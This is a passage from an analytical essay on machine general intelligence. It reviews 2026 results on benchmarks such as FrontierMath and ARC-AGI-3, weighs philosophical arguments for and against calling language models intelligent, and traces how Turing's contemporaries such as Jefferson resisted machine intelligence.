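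After Epoch corrected the FrontierMath test in June 2026, Tier 4 had 43 problems, 41 of them private, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. In September OpenAI claimed a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which is equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. Days later Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

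Someone already knew the answer to every FrontierMath problem in these tiers, so solving them is not the same as discovering new mathematics. To test for discovery, Epoch AI turned to problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. A website lists 1,217 of them, and Epoch counts 652 as still unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selects 68 of the unsolved problems for interest and difficulty, and gives each AI system $300 worth of computing per problem. A solution counts only if the system writes it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

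Nobody had solved either of the two problems before, so two out of 68 is a better result than it may sound after 98 per cent. OpenAI soon claimed to have solved one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, as Mint reports in *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The blogger Zvi explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and that the solutions it found took an average of three hours' computing. One manuscript claims a large advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

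These results still need checking. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* notes that the manuscripts had not yet been peer reviewed, and Zvi reports that OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean proof. For results with a Lean proof, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the problem mathematicians had in mind. Enough results will probably hold up that Lovelace's remark will still not be true of today's machines. However, people chose the 4,000 problems, so the results do not test whether machines can decide which questions are worth asking, which is part of a mathematician's work.

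### Unfamiliar puzzles

A chess program or a model that does mathematics may do well because its training prepared it for that kind of task. The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began in 2019, are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not seen. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent on the second version, and within a year the record had passed 90 per cent.

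ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games and that every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

The scoring penalises trial and error severely. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, a machine that took 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that took 100 scores 1 per cent. A machine that takes fewer actions than the person gets no bonus.

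In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model and type of game were the same both times, but the software connecting them differed.

In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model chooses what to write in its notes after each move, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The other setup uses features, available to OpenAI's customers, that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI made the same change.

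Astra also worked faster and cost less when its reasoning was preserved, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things again. It scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different setups.

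The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. For comparing machines with people, the higher score seems fairer, since the human players kept their memories from one move to the next. Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for this test, but not software built to beat it. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, and Astra fell short on that measure.

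With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level in these games than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had guessed that even a machine that solved the games would need to explore more than a person. Astra wrote compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and what each control did.

But the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize warns that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Companies can also train models on similar games once a test's format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5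 did worse than the older model. One would expect these results if some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on similar games, though the private test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has made animals extremely good at seeing and moving. We use these skills without effort and cannot say how. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels difficult because we are bad at it, and it may be fairly simple to build.

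Moravec's paradox holds less well than it did. Programs now recognise faces and speech, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. The order in which machines gained abilities also doesn't fit the evolutionary explanation well. Vision is far older than language, yet programs could classify photographs well about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts which problems will be hard for AI, and thinks it mainly describes what researchers find worth working on. Few people study tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or too hard for both, so tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other get most of the attention.

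Physical skill remains a weakness, however. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms, with some mistakes, in homes where it had not trained. That October, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a $20,000 household robot. Even with a person controlling it through a virtual-reality headset, it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. In a competition the same year, programs attempted 50 household chores in a simulated home, and the winner earned 26 per cent of the available credit. These results are about a year old, and robots may well have improved since.

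A shortage of data may explain machines' difficulty with physical skills better than evolution does. The internet contains trillions of words but very few records of what a hand feels as it picks up a wet glass. A computer can also check a proof almost instantly, whereas a robot has to practise in real time and breaks things. If these are the main obstacles, they are practical ones, and better simulators or more robots at work could reduce them.

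### Learning and long work

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it can use what it learns only while that information remains in its working text or in notes. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Continuing to train a model can damage what it already knows. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it largely forgot how to add one. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that preserved reasoning and notes can partly make up for fixed parameters within a game, but they don't show that a model could become as useful after a year in an office as a person would.

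Machines also need far more examples than people do, at least at first. A child typically hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. Llama 3.1 trained on over 15 trillion words and fragments of words, roughly 100,000 times as many. After that training, a model can pick up a new game in fewer moves than a person, so the comparison depends on whether the earlier training is counted. Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, so their own experience is only part of what their learning required.

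Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never notices an error, will complete a hundred steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Reliable work depends on catching mistakes as well as avoiding them. The Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, tested AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them, although the systems tested were already scoring very well in examinations. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.

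Even simple factual recall is still unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that this model has the best score on a knowledge test that runs from −100 to +100, but that score is only 54. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a model can decline to answer without penalty. On a hundred questions, a model that scored 54 by getting 54 right and declining to answer the rest would be much safer to rely on than one that reached the same score by getting 77 right and 23 wrong.

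### Forecasts that failed in the other direction

People who believed in thinking machines have also made bad predictions. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs by then. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the psychology prediction still hasn't. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years.

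More recent forecasts have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because programs would be better at the work within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 the United States was still short of radiologists. Programs had become good at finding problems in scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide which scans to do. Hinton has since said he was speaking only of reading images and got the timing wrong.

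Both optimists and sceptics have sometimes made the mistake of judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person. Chess is hard for people, so Hofstadter thought it must require the full range of human abilities. Simon and Newell had a program that could prove theorems in logic, which most people find hard, and they expected machines to gain other human abilities quickly.

Failed forecasts of success were nearly all about dates, so they do not show that machine general intelligence is impossible, only that experts can greatly underestimate the work remaining after impressive results. Failed claims of impossibility bear more directly on human uniqueness. A single success refutes the claim that no machine could ever do something and discredits the reason given for it. In 1989, Kasparov argued that machines lacked intuition and imagination. Someone who now says the same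 about running a company has to explain why a lack of intuition would prevent machines from doing that when it did not prevent them from winning at chess and Go.

These failures do not prove that machines can do everything. People tend to set machines tasks with clear rules and answers that are quick to check, and success at these is weaker evidence that machines could run a company or bring up a child. Success at every task on a list would not prove generality either. Engineers could build eight separate programs, one for each row of the first table, none of which could learn a ninth task. Today's language models are more impressive because a single model can converse, write computer code, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games. But once a task is on a list, companies can train for it. A convincing test of generality would use many kinds of task that the builders could not prepare for,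 including some that take months and some that involve physical work.

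## Disputes over whether machine performance counts as intelligence

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think machines have already done enough to count as generally intelligent. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued this in a *Nature* comment in February 2026. If they are right, general intelligence is no longer unique to humans, and the claim that nothing else could have it is false. Many of their critics accept that language models do impressive things but deny that this amounts to intelligence.

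### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Chen and his colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. They want us to judge machines by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, because that is how we judge one another, without looking inside people's heads to check that they understand.

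Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing's game tests. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues argue that the leading models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

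They also answer critics who say the models lack something that intelligence requires:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| The models have no body | The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They form no goals of their own | An oracle that only answered questions, but answered them accurately, would still be intelligent |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year |
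| They make things up | People also have false memories and assert them confidently |
| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |

The answer about chess works only if intelligence means what a system can already do. If intelligence includes the ability to learn, how much teaching the system needs also matters, because someone who needed ten years to learn each new game would master only a few in a lifetime.

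The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his colleagues shift their definition. People use their brains to control their movements, so a system that can do almost everything a human mind does should be able to control a body. Yet they call this requirement anthropocentric. They could reasonably leave movement out, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but their claim would then be narrower than their opening definition suggests.

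*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to treating "general intelligence" as equivalent to "artificial general intelligence". A ten-year-old has general intelligence but could not do most paid work. So a machine might have general intelligence and still not be AGI under definitions that refer to paid work.

### Whether a known mechanism rules out intelligence

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and his colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for it. But engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically optimising next-word prediction, which Vannacci thinks is enough to explain what they do. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but says that establishing it would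 require behaviour that a machine's known mechanism could not fully account for.

No machine could pass this test if its builders understood it completely, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. We would also have to stop calling one another intelligent if neuroscientists explained everything we do in terms of neurons. It makes more sense to allow two explanations of the same behaviour. The movement of electrons fully accounts for what appears on a calculator's screen, but the calculator is still adding.

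Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing how it works. We can know that natural selection favours bats that leave more offspring without knowing how a bat catches a moth. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers knew how they had trained their model but still had to investigate how it added 36 and 59. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, replies that a complex system need not be mysterious in principle. That is true, but researchers mostly don't yet have the explanation he relies on.

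The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better argument for treating machines differently. In the discussion at Daily Nous, he imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A computer that looked up its replies in the table could converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in behaviour.

No table listing a reply for every possible conversation could exist. If only ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10^100 possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin answers that the size doesn't affect the logical point, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being so large. He is right about the logic, but he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question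 in dispute. The table's size also matters as evidence, because a machine that keeps answering new questions well can't be looking up the answers and must be using a more compact method.

Maudlin also compares machines to imitation fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if you know that many people are making convincing fakes. In the same way, someone who passes a law exam without help can probably reason about law, because nobody can memorise millions of legal documents. A language model may have trained on that many, so the same mark is weaker evidence of the same ability. This is a good reason to test machines more carefully than people, but it does not show how the tests will turn out.

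### Two anthropocentric biases

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. A student who cheats may do well in an exam without knowing the subject, and one who panics may fail despite knowing it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers are quick to suspect language models of succeeding without competence, but seldom consider that a competent model might fail. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of inferring from a failure that a system lacks an ability, when something else in the test may have blocked it.

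Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways to test a language model's grammar. One is to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. The other is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test. The first requires them to judge grammar as well as be sensitive to it. Young children likewise speak grammatically before they can explain what is wrong with a sentence.

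Testing people and language models under unequal conditions can make the models look less capable than they are. In one study, people did better than models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

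Lampinen's explanation is persuasive because the models succeeded once he removed the supposed obstacle. Without that test, someone determined to defend machines could explain away any failure in the same way.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a machine's method because it is not the human one, even when the machine does at least as well as people. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 7 is 4. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do this kind of arithmetic on a 113-hour clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, but the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles using trigonometry. This is a strange way to add, but it works for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. It would be chauvinism to deny that the network can do clock arithmetic because people do it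 differently. It would not be chauvinism to deny this of a program that had memorised a list of sums, since it would fail on any sum that was not on the list.

Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from human writing, so it may seem fair to judge machines by human thought. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but not that a machine must share every feature of them. If we define understanding as something that neurons do, computers fail by definition, whatever experiments show. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing for the Long Now Foundation, criticizes those who insist that a model can only ever be an imitation of an intelligent being, whatever it does. Their position makes human uniqueness a matter of principle, but it rests on a decision about how to use a word.

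Some differences between people and machines are real defects in the machines. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. Chen and his colleagues are right that people also make confident mistakes, but a system that cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong is less useful than one that can. Criticizing machines for this is not chauvinism, because we would consider it a fault in a person too.

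### The ELIZA effect

People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing intelligence in a machine that has none. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If someone typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists hoped to use it to make therapy more widely available. The tendency to read understanding into fluent output is now called the ELIZA effect.

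Bender (2026), a linguist writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains the effect by how people understand language. She argues that listeners use what they know about the speaker and the situation to work out what the speaker must have been trying to convey. People tend to think instead that listeners just unpack a meaning the speaker put into the words. Working out what a speaker meant requires imagining a mind behind the words, and she argues that people do this by reflex even when the words come from a machine that has no mind. On her view, language models, like ELIZA, only manipulate the form of language, and their readers supply the meaning.

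People would imagine a mind behind a chatbot's words whether or not there was one. This is a good reason to distrust the impression of intelligence that a chatbot gives, and it helps explain why a few minutes of small talk is such a poor test, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks a mind. It also has little bearing on tasks that don't depend on a reader's impression, such as when a language model writes a proof in Lean and a computer checks every step. A reader still has to interpret the theorem, but the same would be true of a proof whose human author had died.

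Some critics go further and conclude that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless we have a theoretical reason to think the machine could have it. For Bender, that reason might be a connection between the machine's words and the things they refer to. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this rule has an absurd consequence, which invented numbers can illustrate.

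Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a machine has the connection necessary for understanding language. If it does, the chance that it understands language is 50 per cent before a test and 80 per cent if it passes. Before the test, the overall chance that the machine understands is half of 50 per cent, or 25 per cent.

Now the machine passes the language test. Under the critics' rule, passing is not evidence of understanding while we don't know whether the connection exists, so the overall chance of understanding must stay at 25 per cent. But a machine that has the connection and has passed has an 80 per cent chance of understanding. Both figures can hold only if the chance that the connection exists has fallen to about 31 per cent, since 80 per cent of 31 per cent is about 25 per cent. Passing would then be evidence against a connection between the machine's words and the world, and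 failing would be evidence for one.

A critic could make the weaker claim that behaviour is only weak evidence of intelligence. Rushing replies that this version either has the same fault or implies that sophisticated behaviour is very common in the world. The second implication no longer seems absurd, because millions of people now see sophisticated writing from machines every day. Still, the critic now accepts that behaviour is some evidence, and has to say how much would be enough.

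### Whether human intelligence is general

The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and his co-authors doubt that even humans have general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people are good at the kinds of tasks that mattered to their ancestors' survival and cannot see how much lies outside that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. They argue that he is not good at chess compared with computers, and that we think he is because we compare him with other humans.

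Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to the paper, they hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

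They are right about the fraction. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover about 10^30 combinations. Most of the possible rules follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise every answer, which no person or computer could do.

Neither view supports the case for human uniqueness. If LeCun and his co-authors are right, people don't have generality, so it can't be what makes them unique. If Hassabis is right, people share it with any ordinary computer that has enough time and memory, since the computer could try one program after another until it found one that fitted the data.

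Someone who believes in human uniqueness could answer that only people can learn such a wide range of useful things, including medicine, plumbing and law. LeCun and his co-authors would largely agree, since they call the human ability to adapt "incredible". But this claim is about how many kinds of task people can learn, and a machine could catch up by learning more kinds.

### Social and embodied intelligence

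An article in The Conversation from February 2026 argues that comparing one person with one machine is a category error because human intelligence belongs mainly to groups. Scientists rely on shared methods and one another's criticism, and they think in a language that thousands of people developed over thousands of years. Groups can outperform even their cleverest members. The article also argues that abstract thought develops from touch, movement and shared attention in infancy, a foundation that language models lack. They have only text, and about 80 per cent of online content is in just ten languages.

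Comparing a machine with one person favors the machine in one way, because a model that passes a medical exam draws on the work of thousands of doctors and researchers, though so does a medical student. If intelligence belonged only to groups, no single person would have it, and a machine that matched a person would still fall far short of humanity. But a shipwrecked sailor who works out how to collect rainwater is using general intelligence with nobody else there. Having learned much of what she knows from other people explains how she acquired her intelligence, but doesn't make it the group's.

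The article is more convincing about what machines may fail to learn from text. A comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites law professors who found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, which leave out reasons that often decide a case. A young lawyer learns these reasons by working with judges. A machine might learn them too if people let it take part in the same work or recorded more of what they normally leave unsaid.

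Whether intelligence requires a body is harder to test. Hawking's life shows that someone can keep their intelligence after losing the ability to move, but not that they could have developed it without moving, because he grew up with a working body and fell ill at about 21. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence, since some never crawl or walk and their intelligence is generally normal. But they can still see, hear and feel, so this evidence does not show whether a mind could develop from text alone.

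LeCun and his co-authors reject the idea that language is enough. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A language model without a body would fail, but this failure, like an inability to do plumbing, counts against it only under definitions of AGI that include physical work.

The social and embodied view mostly describes something other than general intelligence. A machine might have general intelligence without belonging to a community, caring about anyone or being answerable for what it does. To establish that these traits are a barrier, someone would have to show that general intelligence depends on them and that machines can't have them. The Conversation claims only that there is "no evidence" that machines can take part in this side of human thought, which leaves open whether they could.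 Engineers can also put programs in robots, connect them to cameras and have them check one another's work.

### Evidence that would separate competence from imitation

The obvious way to detect an imitator is to set it an unfamiliar kind of task, since new examples of a familiar task are not enough. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that this does not show the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

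Sceptics often say that language models can only interpolate, meaning fill in gaps between examples they have seen. Another commenter at Leiter Reports replies that interpolation is hard even to define for data with many features. If you measure the heights of 100 people, the next person has a 98 per cent chance of falling between the shortest and the tallest. With 1,000 unrelated measurements, the chance that the next person falls within the range on every one is about two in a billion. Almost everything is outside the range of past examples in some respect, so it is more useful to ask how a task differs from those in training. This is hard to answer because companies rarely publish their training data in full. Private tests and unsolved problems partly avoid this difficulty.

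Researchers can also change one part of a task and check whether performance changes as it should. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the horse Clever Hans this way. Hans answered well when the questioner knew the answer and badly when the questioner did not, though the arithmetic was the same. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites the horse as a warning and suggests studying AI with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research that applied the same idea to medical AI. The models still answered accurately when key information was missing, which suggests that they relied on something other than the evidence a doctor would use.

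Such a test can still be hard to interpret, as a dispute about analogies shows. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did as well as the average person, or better, on letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABD, then IJK becomes IJL. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models similar puzzles using a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins X, Y, L, K, W, B, F and XYL becomes XYK, then KWB becomes KWF. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general grasp of analogy.

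Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. This supports their explanation, though a sceptic could object that people did not need the help. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the analogy, but weak evidence that it could do the whole task alone.

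Looking inside a model can sometimes settle what its answers leave unclear. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal record of which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the record, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Altering the record was important because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, researchers can find a pattern inside a network that has little to do with what the network does.

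Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result with a model trained on New York taxi journeys. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its directions contained many streets that do not exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the real streets, the model's accuracy fell to 67 per cent. A driver who knew the city would have found a way round, a difference that the original directions alone would not have revealed.

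The networks in these two studies were small, and each performed only one task. Researchers can trace parts of what a large language model does, such as adding two numbers, but nobody can yet follow every step it takes to write a legal argument or a long proof. Evidence for abilities like these still comes mainly from behaviour, and is best tested by carefully varying the task.

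## Historical evidence that status shaped resistance to machine intelligence

Better tests may not persuade people who have a personal reason to deny that machines can think. Turing suspected that many of his opponents had such a reason. His 1948 report lists five objections to intelligent machines. The first is people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have "any rivals in intellectual power". He thought intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone, since "they have more to lose".

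### Turing's suspicion

Turing had made the point more sharply in February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards. He expected the computer to take over both jobs eventually. But he warned that the masters might refuse to give up theirs, defending themselves with excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

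Gonçalves (2023) argues in *Irony with a Point* that Turing aimed his irony at senior men around him. In November 1946, the physicist Douglas Hartree had written to The Times that computers could do only what people told them to do. Charles Darwin, the director of Turing's laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, backed Hartree in his own letter. He wrote that much of the brain works automatically, that engineers could hope to imitate only this part, and that computers would increase the need for thought. According to Gonçalves, Turing rejected this division, under which machines would replace clerks but not professors.

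In 1950 Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, the argument that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He admitted that people seldom say this openly, but thought the feeling affects most of those who consider the question. He added that people would most like someone to show that humans are *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their "commanding position". If he was right, we would expect people who worry about status to prefer uniqueness in principle to factual uniqueness, because machines could later match abilities that only humans happen to have now.

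In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said that if machines came to think better than people, we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species, even if we could still switch them off. In another radio talk that year, he predicted great opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

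Pride in one's species and fear for one's job would produce different patterns of resistance. Resistance from pride need not depend on occupation, since a bus driver can be as proud of being human as a surgeon is. Resistance from fear should be strongest among people whose own work a machine might do, and they might happily accept the automation of someone else's. Darwin's letter fits this second pattern, but it also fits the fact that computers in 1946 did little besides arithmetic.

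Turing's remarks are good evidence of what he believed about his opponents' motives, but he cited no survey and named nobody in these passages, so they only weakly support the claim that he was right. He also attributed many people's doubts to their experience of machines. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, most of them ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines are like this. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

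Someone who doubts machine intelligence because they have generalised from too few examples is making an honest mistake, not acting out of pride. They should change their mind when they meet a different sort of machine. Someone protecting their status would be more likely to look for a new reason to deny it. The most useful historical evidence is therefore how doubters responded when the machines improved.

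### Jefferson's lecture

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, was one of Turing's main opponents. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons, Jefferson (1949) said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. The machine would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused.

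García (2024), in *Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy*, sets out the rest of the case. Most of it concerns how brains and computers work, and later machines have tested much of it:

| Jefferson's argument | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| A thinking machine would have to write from feeling | Language models write sonnets, but nobody has shown that they feel anything |
| Hormones and emotion colour thought, so nerves alone cannot explain behaviour | Programs without hormones can pass for people in short chats, though this does not show how people think |
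| People can lose large parts of the brain without serious loss of memory, but computers so far cannot lose parts safely | Engineers can often delete many connections from a trained neural network with little effect |
| A machine answers only the problems its operator has arranged | Language models answer questions that nobody foresaw |
| A machine would have to form new concepts and find words for them | Disputed, though AI systems have proved new theorems |

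Jefferson illustrated the point about hormones with an electromechanical tortoise. It might fool a credulous onlooker, he said, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". In the first version of Turing's imitation game, a man pretends to be a woman. Gonçalves suggests in *Can machines think?* that Turing meant this partly as an answer to Jefferson, to show that a machine could learn behaviour Jefferson attributed to sex hormones.

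Turing replied that the demand for feeling, taken to its extreme, would stop us knowing that other people think, because we could be sure only by being them. In practice we find out whether students understand a poem by questioning them. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine replying that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep giving such answers "an easy contrivance". Turing's reply is a good defence of using conversation as evidence of thought. It does not show that such a machine would feel anything, but general intelligence does not obviously require feeling.

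Jefferson also had professional concerns. Gonçalves describes him as treating physicists and mathematicians as invaders of a subject that belonged to physicians. Jefferson did say they had invaded it, but in the full sentence, which García quotes, he called the invasion "by no means unwelcome" because it brought new ideas for comparison. He still thought medicine should provide the answer, and that physicists underestimated how complex the nervous system is and left out whatever did not suit their view. These opinions are some evidence that he was defending his territory, but a neurosurgeon in 1949 might also reasonably have expressed them to people who had never seen how complicated a brain is.

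Jefferson was more open about his political and religious concerns. He said that the idea of thinking machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wears away religious beliefs that support good conduct. Hartree expressed a similar fear in a 1946 interview about computers, saying that the fashion for belittling human reason "leads straight to Nazism". An editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, which published Jefferson's lecture, warned that a materialist cannot explain values. But Jefferson did not rest his case on an immaterial soul. García argues that he looked for the causes of thought in the body, and Jefferson suggested that the number of connections in a nervous system might explain how varied its behaviour can be.

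Wounded status might explain why Jefferson wanted his own profession to have the last word. That explanation would not answer any of the arguments in the table, or his political worry about what would happen to society if people came to believe in thinking machines. The worry would be an example of the heads-in-the-sand objection only if he had inferred from the danger that such machines were impossible, but he gave separate reasons for thinking them impossible.

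Gonçalves points out that Jefferson, Hartree and the chemist Michael Polanyi, who all argued with Turing, held more prestigious posts than he did. They had status to lose, but their behaviour only partly fits the claim that this made them resist machine intelligence. Hartree had helped to secure the Royal Society's funding for the computing laboratory at Manchester, so his standing rose with the success of computers. He also called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether a machine could in principle learn to think for itself. Jefferson joined Turing and Polanyi at a seminar on minds and machines in October 1949, and the minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record him comparing ways to study the brain.

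In a 1960 postscript, Jefferson called his lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions" and said people had claimed a closer likeness between computers and brains than the facts justified. People usually remember their own motives kindly, so this is not strong evidence of his. But he was right about the computers of 1949, since the Manchester machine had run its first program only a year earlier.

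### Armer and Taube

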